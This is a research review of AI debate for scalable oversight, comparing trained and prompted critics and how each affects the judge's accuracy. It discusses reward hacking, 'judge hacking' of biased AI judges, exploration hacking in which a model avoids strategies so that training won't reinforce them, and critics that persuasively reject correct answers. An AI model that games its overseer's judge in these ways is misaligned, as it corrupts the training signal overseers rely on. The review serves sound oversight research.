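# Trained and prompted critics in AI debate: when training the critic makes the judge more accurate

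## The debate game, its players and what is measured

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot reliably answer or check alone, a problem known as scalable oversight. Two models argue about an answer in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict is used as the reward for training the models. Training on human approval works when people can tell good answers from bad ones, but otherwise it teaches models to produce answers that only look good. Debate is meant to help the judge by having a second capable model look for faults in the answer.

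Many experiments run debates between finished models and ask only whether the judge reaches better verdicts. The original proposal, however, concerns training.

### The proposal of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines the game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour the agent that gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximize its own chance of winning. After training, the agents can answer without debating, because the debate's purpose is to train them.

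The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent facing a capable opponent does best by telling the truth, because the opponent would expose a lie and win. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may fail in some settings, such as when judges cling to what they already believe. The two agents must also be roughly equal in ability, since a much stronger agent could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues address this with self-play, in which both agents use the same weights and every improvement on one side makes the other side's task harder.

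A two-move version of the game, which the paper uses for its theory, comes closest to what later experiments run. Alice picks an answer *x* and wants the judge to say yes; Bob sees it, picks a reply *y* and wants the judge to say no. Let H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 when the judge, shown the question *q* and both moves, says yes. Alice can win exactly when

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, when some answer survives every possible reply. The word "every" carries the theoretical case for a strong critic. A mediocre objection tests the answer against a single *y*, while the formula asks for the most damaging one. But H is the judge's verdict, which can differ from the truth. If a misleading reply would make the judge reject a correct answer, the formula counts that reply just as it counts a genuine refutation, and a critic that searches harder may find more of both.

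In theory, longer games let the judge settle harder problems. If the number of moves grows polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even though the judge performs only a quick check. A judge who checks one agent's answer without an opponent can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect practical training to find perfect play.

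"AI safety via debate" reports one small experiment, in which two players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as judge. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The paper keeps the judge fixed on the grounds that training it alongside the players would require the true answers that debate should make unnecessary. Later training experiments have mostly kept the judge fixed too.

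### One round, from question to reward

Recent work often gives the two models different jobs. A proposer writes an answer, a critic comments on it, and the judge rules on the answer alone. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use this form at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.)

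In an invented example, the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list of whole numbers that always contains at least two distinct values. The proposer submits `sorted(xs)[-2]`, explaining that sorting puts the largest number last and the second-largest just before it. A good critique shows that the program is wrong by giving the input [3, 5, 5], for which it returns 5 instead of 3. The judge may not have considered repeated values, but it can quickly check this one case. A poor critique would be that the program crashes on an empty list, which the task rules out.

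Some protocols then let the proposer reply. A rebuttal would be weak here. The proposer might insist that the second 5 counts as second-largest, but the word "distinct" in the task rules that out. Rebuttals matter more when the critic is wrong. Suppose the proposer had submitted `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, which removes repeats first, and the critic had claimed that it fails on the same list. The proposer could then trace the program step by step and show that it returns 3.

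Kenton and colleagues sample the judge's verdict eight times and set the proposer's reward *r* to the share of votes in its favour. The critic receives 1 − *r*. If two of the eight votes accept the faulty program after the good critique, the proposer receives 0.25 and the critic 0.75. If six accept it after the poor critique, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The research group Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), gets a smoother score by having the judge answer in one word and dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

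Rewarding the critic with 1 − *r* departs from the 2018 game, where Irving and colleagues stressed that nobody has to lie, since both agents may defend the same answer. A critic rewarded with 1 − *r* gets nothing extra for conceding that an answer is right, and it gains whenever it talks the judge out of accepting one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton openly accept this in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare the critic to a highly motivated attorney who argues one side regardless of the facts, and at deployment they keep only the proposer's first answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead lets the critic agree or disagree with the proposer, and both can win or lose. This critic is closer to a checker than an advocate, and results from one kind of critic may not carry over to the other.

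### What "a better critic" can mean

The easiest way to change the critic is to change its instructions. Kenton and colleagues wrote one prompt that casts the critic as an "Honest Broker", who should confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that change the outcome. In another, they ask the critic for the strongest evidence against the solution. In its coding prompt, Arcadia Alignment tells the critic to trace the program on small inputs and edge cases, and forbids it to concede. A critic changed only through its instructions is a prompted critic. It can start out as capable as the proposer, but its weights stay fixed while the proposer improves.

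Sampling can improve the critic without changing its weights. In best-of-N selection, the same prompted model writes, say, ten critiques of one answer, the judge scores the proposer after each, and the experimenter keeps the critique that gives the proposer the lowest score. This produces an optimized critic. The sampled critiques can differ widely in their effect on the judge. For one faulty program, Arcadia Alignment report a critique that found no counterexample and left the proposer with a win probability of 0.59, and another that named a failing input and reduced it to zero. However, selection can only choose among critiques the model already writes, and it doesn't improve the model for the next question.

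After each batch of debates, training updates the critic's weights to make the kinds of critique that earned high rewards more likely across all questions. A trained critic can therefore learn a general skill, such as constructing small counterexamples, or a trick that works on this judge whatever the question. Best-of-N is a limited stand-in for training because it cannot show how such habits develop.

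In self-play, Kenton and colleagues use a single set of weights for both roles and distinguish them by prompt, so training the critic also changes the proposer. They note that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning. Sharing weights could also help, since practice at finding errors might lead the model to make fewer of them. Some of the benefit of training the critic would then come from better proposals rather than from helping the judge.

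### Reward from an AI judge, and what to compare it with

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives the scores from human preferences. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model instead of human raters. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of RLAIF. In the standard version, a language model compares pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict its preferences. In the direct version, the language model itself grades each answer during training. Debate with a frozen AI judge resembles the direct version, except that the judge reads a critique before it decides.

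Brown-Cohen and Kenton give a practical reason for using AI judges. Writing quality and open-ended research have no automatic test, and a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, far more than people could read in time to steer training. But using an AI judge brings its errors into the training objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes RLAIF as substituting an AI proxy for the probability that a human would prefer one answer to another, and notes that bias in the proxy can distort what the model learns. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use the term "judge hacking" for exploiting the biases of a human or AI judge, which either player in a debate can do.

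To find out what debate adds, experimenters commonly compare it with two other conditions. One removes the critic, so the proposer answers, the judge rules, and the verdict is the reward, which is plain RLAIF. The other is consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer at length, unopposed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF and made the consultant defend the wrong answer half of the time. In the "open" consultancy of Elasky and colleagues, the proposer defends whatever answer it produced. Forcing a consultant to argue for answers it would not have given can weaken the baseline and so make debate look better than it should.

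The other condition replaces the judge with the true answer. The proposer earns 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, a method known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). It requires tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming, and serves as an approximate ceiling. In the debate runs the researchers keep the true answers out of the reward and use them only for measurement. Kenton and colleagues then express debate's benefit as the share of the gap it closes:

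$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{debate}-\text{no critic}}{\text{true-answer reward}-\text{no critic}},$$

where each term is the proposer's peak accuracy under that condition. If training without a critic reached 70%, debate 75% and true-answer reward 80%, debate would have recovered half of the gap.

Comparing a run that has a trained critic with a run that has no critic does not isolate the value of *training* the critic, because the runs differ both in whether a critic is present and in whether it learns. Separating these effects requires another run in which the proposer trains against a prompted critic and everything else stays the same.

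### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct. Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts on those answers that are correct. Studies differ in which of the two they treat as the outcome. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) put judge accuracy in their title, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, while Arcadia Alignment care mainly about proposer accuracy, because the proposer is the model that training produces.

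Judge accuracy can rise even when the judge gets no better. A judge that accepts every answer is 50% accurate when half of the answers are right, and 90% accurate when the proposer improves to 90 right answers in 100. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues instead report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is calculated from four counts: right answers accepted (true positives, TP), right answers rejected (false negatives, FN), wrong answers accepted (false positives, FP) and wrong answers rejected (true negatives, TN).

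$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\times TN-FP\times FN}{\sqrt{\text{accepted}\times\text{right}\times\text{wrong}\times\text{rejected}}}$$

The four totals under the root are the answers the judge accepted (TP + FP), the right answers (TP + FN), the wrong answers (FP + TN) and the answers the judge rejected (FN + TN).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to +1, when every verdict is right, and coin tossing has an expected value of 0 (Chicco and Jurman, 2020, *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*). For a judge that accepts everything, the MCC is undefined, and Chicco and Jurman justify setting it to 0. Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in the judge's MCC as their sign of reward hacking, in which a model wins reward by exploiting errors in how its work is scored.

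The following invented figures show how the two accuracies can diverge. Each column covers 100 answers, before and after a proposer and critic train together against a frozen judge.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 40 | 35 |
| Right answers rejected (FN) | 10 | 35 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 40 | 27 |
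| **Proposer accuracy** | **50%** | **70%** |
| **Judge accuracy** | **80%** | **62%** |
| **Judge MCC** | **0.60** | **0.38** |

Before training, the MCC is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.60. After training, it is (35 × 27 − 3 × 35) / √(38 × 70 × 30 × 62), or about 840 / 2,224 = 0.38. Little of the fall comes from the change in the share of right answers. If the judge had still accepted 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the MCC with 70 right answers would have been 0.57.

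The judge has become much harsher and now rejects half of the right answers, as one might expect if the critic had learned to attack good work persuasively. But the proposer still does better by giving right answers, because the judge accepts 50% of them and only 10% of wrong ones. Proposer accuracy can therefore rise while judge accuracy falls. Arcadia Alignment point out that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average, like that of an imperfect reward model in ordinary training.

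Whether training the critic helped depends on how the system will be used. The proposer improved, which helps a developer who will release it alone. But the judge's verdicts became less reliable, which is a problem for anyone who plans to run the debate in use and rely on the verdict to decide which answers to trust. Even the proposer's improvement may not have required training the critic, since a proposer trained against a prompted critic might also have reached 70%, perhaps without making the verdicts less reliable.

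When does updating the critic's weights make the proposer or the judge more accurate than prompting the critic alone does? A prompted critic may already provide most of the gain, and training may be worthwhile only once the proposer has learned to exploit the judge. Training the critic could also do harm, and we need to find out under what conditions.

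## What a prompted critic gives the judge, and where that gain stops

Training a critic is worthwhile only if it helps the judge more than prompting the same critic does. Early evidence suggested that prompting might not help much. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, staged debates between two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro on nine sets of two-option questions, with other models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A tougher test is whether debate beats the judge answering alone. It did for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, gave Gemini 1.0 Pro no significant gain, and made Gemma 7B less accurate.

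Kenton and colleagues report two further results that bear on training. In one experiment, they sampled four arguments for each turn and had the debater model pick the most persuasive. This seemed to make the debater more persuasive but did not make the judge significantly more accurate. They took this as a mildly bad sign for debate as a training method. In another, one side defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges rejected that side's wrong choices much more often than an unopposed consultant's, but they also accepted its right choices somewhat less often.

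### Five pairings of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such uneven results. They paired strong debaters with weaker judges from the same developer. Three pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, which are graded by hidden tests. The other two worked on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce exactly the right output grid. The debater solved more than its judge in every pair, but the margin varied widely. Qwen3.5-122B solved 74% of the programming problems, while its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

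The critic reads the proposer's answer, works through it and states whether it agrees. The proposer and critic then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches. The comparison condition is open consultancy, which has no critic. The researchers generally reused the same proposer answers in every format, so differences in the verdicts mostly reflect what the judge read.

They score the judge by macro-F1. In terms of the four counts behind the MCC,

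$$F_1^{\text{right}}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN},\qquad F_1^{\text{wrong}}=\frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN},$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 74 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts them all. Its accuracy is 74%, but its F1 is 0.85 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in four formats, as reported in a later write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The last column gives a score for the critic's own decision to agree or disagree, calculated here from the error rates in the original paper.

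| Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate | Critic itself |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, ARC | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, ARC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
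| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points for both the larger Qwen pairing and Gemini, and by 15.7 for Opus. The gpt-oss pairing gained 1.4 points and the smaller Qwen pairing lost 0.2, neither of which differs reliably from zero. The ARC estimates are rough because there were so few puzzles. The 95% interval for Opus, for example, runs from about 6 to 26 points. The two null results don't rule out a small benefit, since the experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than 3 to 5 points.

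The size of the code result also depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to construct its own test of the program. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions and two related clauses, consultancy improved from 0.69 to 0.77 and debate hardly changed. The gap between them shrank to 7.3 points, which they treat as the safer estimate. The original prompt had apparently made the Qwen judge more likely to reject correct programs when it heard from only one side.

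Most of the benefit came from catching wrong answers. The share of verdicts that accepted a wrong program fell from 16.0% under consultancy to 8.7% under debate for the larger Qwen pairing, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. Wrongful rejections of right answers barely changed. Elasky and colleagues consider it more valuable to reduce wrongful acceptances, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces the proposer's flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. That somewhat understates the harm of wrongful rejections. Many training algorithms score each attempt against the others, so rejecting a right answer can push the model away from good work.

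A critic can also help by agreeing, as it did when Opus 4.5 was the judge. Shown only the answer, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct grids that it could not have produced itself. Adding the critic's opening raised the judge's acceptance of correct grids by 33 points. A critic rewarded only for rejections would not be rewarded for this kind of agreement.

### Why two pairings gained nothing

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic has an advantage that the judge can use. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The larger Qwen critic led its judge by about 19 points of macro-F1, the Gemini critic by 18 and the Opus critic by 12. The smaller Qwen critic led by less than one point, and the gpt-oss critic was about 6 points worse than its judge.

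The gain from debate depended on whether the debater was better than the judge at checking answers. It wasn't enough for the debater to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairings, including the two that gained nothing.

The judge must also test what the critic tells it. To measure this, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of verdicts and record whether the judge had done work of its own, such as tracing the program or building a counterexample. These are the shares of *correct* verdicts in which it had:

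| Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge did more checking without a critic. With one, it mostly summarized what the two sides had said, and its rate of checking fell from 67% to 16%. The rates have margins of error of 10 points or more, but the drop is too large for sampling error to explain. The rates also rely on an AI reviewer's labels, which the researchers had not compared with human ones.

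Two transcripts show the difference a critic can make. In one problem, the program must build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or report that no such tree exists. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program ruled out only sums below *n*. Without a critic, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct lower bound. The judge derived the bound again and tested the program with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, a case neither debater had run. The program returned a tree with a sum of 5 instead of 3, so the judge rejected the program.

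In the other transcript, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program failed when *n* = 0. The program printed 4 instead of 1, though the critic misreported the output as 0. The judge replied with a table in which it claimed that the code treated *n* = 0 as a special case and printed 1, but the code contained no such line. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Even the successful judges look less careful in the later write-up. Elasky and colleagues found that, for the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies correctly) fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" despite its instructions to verify. Critics tend to err on harder questions, so some of that fall would probably have happened even without rubber stamping.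 The high checking rates don't rule out rubber stamping, because they cover only correct verdicts, and a judge that confirms a sound counterexample may still accept a false one.

This explanation is still a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, because it rests on only five pairings. In their data, neither the critic's advantage nor the judge's checking appeared without the other, so we cannot tell whether either alone would have been enough. Every judge also came from the same developer as its critic, and related models may miss the same errors.

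Elasky and colleagues also tested three pairings on competition mathematics problems. Debate beat consultancy in two of them, bringing the total to five of eight pairings. One of the two was gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code, so a pairing's success seems to depend on the task as well as the models. But the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.750 when it saw only the answer. The consultant's arguments had made the judge worse, and debate only made up the loss. Judging from the answer alone is closer to plain RLAIF than consultancy is, so for anyone choosing a training reward, debate with gpt-oss offered no gain. The larger Qwen pairing did improve on the answer-only baseline, from 0.641 to 0.690.

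### Extra speeches, extra advice and the choice of score

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening. In the three pairings that gained, full debate and the opening-only version produced the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions. Rebuttals changed more verdicts in the smaller Qwen pairing, 104 from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but they did not improve the judge's score. A single critique is also cheaper. For the larger Qwen pairing, the opening-only format cost about 2 cents per problem and full debate about 6, not counting the proposer's original answer. These figures are for finished models, and rebuttals may matter more once someone optimizes or trains the debaters.

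Elasky and colleagues tested whether any second opinion would help the judge as much as criticism by having two consultants independently write and defend their own answers to the programming problems. Macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing, a gain that could easily be chance, and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller pairing. At least on code, a second advocate did not help the judge as much as a critic who examined the proposed answer. The team did not run this control on ARC.

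A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' post objected to the use of F1, which favours judges that divide their verdicts evenly. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers. When half of the answers are right, a judge that accepts answers at random has an expected macro-F1 of about 0.50 if it accepts half of them and about 0.40 if it accepts 90%. Debate could therefore score higher than consultancy just by making the judge accept fewer answers.

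In reply, the researchers calculated what random guessing would score at the acceptance rates they had observed. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, guessing would score 0.498 under debate and 0.487 under consultancy, a difference of about one point, while the measured difference was 14 points. Plain accuracy rose by 7.6 points, and balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose by 14.3. Both ARC pairings gained about 11 points of plain accuracy. The objection therefore does not account for the main results. It is stronger in mathematics, where the larger Qwen pairing's macro-F1 rose by 15.5 points but its accuracy rose by only 2.5 and its balanced accuracy by 6.3.

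The same commenter thought the set-up was more like an assisted grader than a debate, because the critic may agree. Elasky and colleagues accept that their game is not adversarial and want to test both adversarial and non-adversarial games under training.

### The critic's accuracy as a ceiling

In the three pairings where the judge gained, its macro-F1 came within about 3 points of the critic's. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's ability to classify answers, and there was little sign that it could do much better by adding its own knowledge.

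A further test of the larger Qwen pairing on code supports the same conclusion. Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that was already serving as proposer and critic, and tried both models as judge with the original and the simpler prompt. When the judge saw only the answer, its score ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 across the four combinations. In full debate it stayed between 0.83 and 0.85, just below the critic's 0.86. The stronger judge therefore gained less from the critic. Under the original prompt, switching to it cut debate's lead over consultancy from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

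None of these experiments trained a model, so any implication for training is an inference. If the critic's accuracy limits the judge's, training the critic to classify answers more accurately could raise judge accuracy. The prompted critics clearly had room to improve at finding faults, since their published error rates imply that they endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers they saw. In most of the endorsements that the AI reviewer examined, the critic had adopted the proposer's reading of the task and checked the answer against that.

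Training could also make objections easier to check. A judge that can tell sound objections from unsound ones could become more accurate than the critic by accepting only the sound ones. This would help most on code, where the critics rejected right answers in 3.0% to 10.7% of their decisions, compared with less than 2% on ARC. The rates probably differ because a false rule can be tested against several worked examples, while a false trace looks plausible to a judge that can't run the program. One critic rejected a correct tournament program after skipping a line that updated a counter when simulating it. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same faulty simulation.

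A judge that treats the critique as one more opinion and does not check it would gain from neither improvement. If some judges instead accept whatever the critic says, their verdicts would become more accurate as the critic does, but any new way the critic found to mislead them would also work. Training would help these judges only while it made the critic more accurate, and a reward for winning does not guarantee that.

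### Human judges and cooperating experts

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a sharper contrast between human and AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended one statement each over three turns. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

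Most AI judges did not benefit. When the researchers did not alter the judges' beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, the only statistically significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B had a statistically significant drop from 72.3% to 47.5%. When a system prompt gave the judges a true or false prior belief about the subject, GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, while the other proprietary models hardly changed. The three small open models lost between 8 and 11 points on average, whichever method the researchers used to instil the belief.

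*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* somewhat overstates the contrast in its title. The human judges started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, and they finished well below where most of the AI judges had started. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI models already knew many of the facts, and that debate helps most when it supplies something the judge lacks. This fits the need for a critic that knows more than the judge. Gemma's accuracy may also have fallen because it could not check the arguments it read, though the study did not measure that ability. One debater always had to argue for a falsehood, so these judges faced a harder task than judges who heard from a critic that was free to agree.

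If weak judges struggle to weigh opposing arguments, the strong models could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 expert-level multiple-choice cases on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its original answer. In the cooperative condition, the models looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weak judges reached 62.1% accuracy with the cooperative format and 49.2% with debate. They reached 57.0% when they read two independent sets of arguments, so debate did worse than no interaction between the models.

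The judges contributed very little to that result. The two experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in the runs that Jiang and colleagues checked, the judge accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. The more accurate expert in each pair was right in 64.6% of cases on average, so always trusting that expert would have done slightly better than the whole procedure. With stronger judges the advantage disappeared, and debate scored about 3 points higher. As in the code and logic experiments, a judge that accepts what it is told can be no more accurate than its advisers. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts generally reason in good faith. Because they kept only questions on which the experts disagreed, their figures leave out cases in which both experts start with the same wrong answer.

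## How pressure on the proposer changes what a trained critic is worth

Experiments with models that are no longer being trained test a critic only on the answers the proposer already gives. When the proposer is trained with the judge's verdict as its reward, it shifts towards answers that win, and a critic that could handle the original answers may not handle the new ones. The value of training the critic should therefore depend on how much this optimization has changed the proposer's answers.

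### A fixed critic and a trained one set different problems

Let J(*a*, *c*) be the judge's score, between 0 and 1, for answer *a* after it has read critique *c*. Let *c*₀ be the prompted critic and *c*₀(*a*) the critique it writes of *a*. A proposer trained against this critic faces the problem

$$\max_a\; J(a, c_0(a)).$$

Because *c*₀ never changes, the expression depends only on the answer, so the critic is in effect part of the judge. The combined score may be much better than the judge's own, but the proposer is still optimizing against a fixed reward with fixed errors, as in plain RLAIF.

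If the critic is also trained, and trained perfectly, the problem becomes

$$\max_a\, \min_c\; J(a,c).$$

This is a graded version of the 2018 formula, in which an answer had to survive every possible reply. The theoretical case for debate is about this second game. Irving and colleagues hoped that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a guarantee of this kind for formal problems: when a claim is true, the player defending it has a strategy that wins with at least a set probability, whatever the opponent does. Right answers can then survive any critic, but wrong answers lose only if the critic finds the refutation, so a weak critic lets some of them through.

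We can write the difference between the two problems as

$$J(a,c_0(a)) = \min_c J(a,c) + s(a), \qquad s(a)\ge 0,$$

where *s*(*a*) is how much further the most damaging critique would lower the score. A proposer facing the prompted critic can raise its reward by finding answers that withstand any criticism. It can also do so by finding answers with a large *s*(*a*), which withstand only this critic. The reward is the same either way. The case for training the critic is that it shrinks *s*(*a*) on the answers the proposer is moving towards.

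In practice, a trained critic only approximates the minimum. It learns from the answers the proposer currently gives and may lose its skill against older ones. Irving and colleagues worried that agents might become honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to the next dishonest variation. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write that before relying on debate training, a developer would have to show, among other things, that it has reached an approximate global equilibrium, with both players close to their best strategies. They do not think anyone can yet show this convincingly.

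As a partial check, they suggest holding the proposer fixed, training the critic further and seeing whether the proposer's reward falls. They intend this as a test for exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. The size of the fall would also give a rough estimate of the average *s*(*a*) on the proposer's current answers.

### Perfect play cannot repair a biased judge

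Like the 2018 formula, the minimum counts misleading critiques as well as sound ones. Suppose that, with the prompted critic, the judge scores a right answer 0.8 and a wrong answer 0.6. A critic trained to win might find a false but persuasive objection that lowers the right answer's score to 0.3, but nothing that lowers the wrong answer's score below 0.4, because the wrong answer fits something the judge already believes. The proposer then does best by giving the wrong answer, so the outcome is worse than with the prompted critic even though both players have played perfectly.

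Random mistakes matter less than a systematic bias, which pushes the proposer in the same direction every time. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out over training. Irving and colleagues argued that above some threshold of judging ability, only the models' capacity would limit debate in practice. They left open whether people are above that threshold.

In theory, even rare errors can do a lot of harm. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) assume a judge for whom only the true answer to each question can be defended against all replies. If the debaters know how this judge decides, optimal adversarial play always gives the right answer. But real debaters have to learn how the judge decides from one verdict at a time, without ever seeing the true answers.

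For any constant *d* above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct problems that the best deterministic learner can learn with at most *d* mistakes, provided every verdict is sound. If *k* verdicts are corrupted, every learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the error rate can approach the rate of corruption. These are worst cases built for a proof, so they don't show how often a language model would go wrong. More competition between the players is not always better, even when the judge is sound. In other constructions, adversarial debaters never learn the task, while cooperating debaters learn it after a constant number of mistakes.

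A low average error rate does not guarantee that a judge will be accurate in a debate, because training the debaters changes which questions the judge has to rule on. The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a human judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of ordinary questions. Trained debaters might steer the debate towards questions that the judge mostly gets wrong.

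The post proposes letting the critic overrule the judge on a share ε of questions, so that an answer wins only if its supporting argument would still hold with that many errors. A commenter objected that the critic could use all its overrides on the few questions that matter to the answer, which would make right answers lose too.

### What over-optimization looks like

Even without a trained critic, if a model optimizes hard enough against a fixed, imperfect reward, its score keeps rising while the quality the reward is meant to measure levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, optimized a language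 model against each proxy, and tracked the true reward.

They measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. Its unit here is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward *R* followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

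In both formulas, β sets how strongly over-optimization lowers the reward. The fitted values of α and β differ between the two methods. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples.

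For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence follows from the number of samples:

$$\text{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

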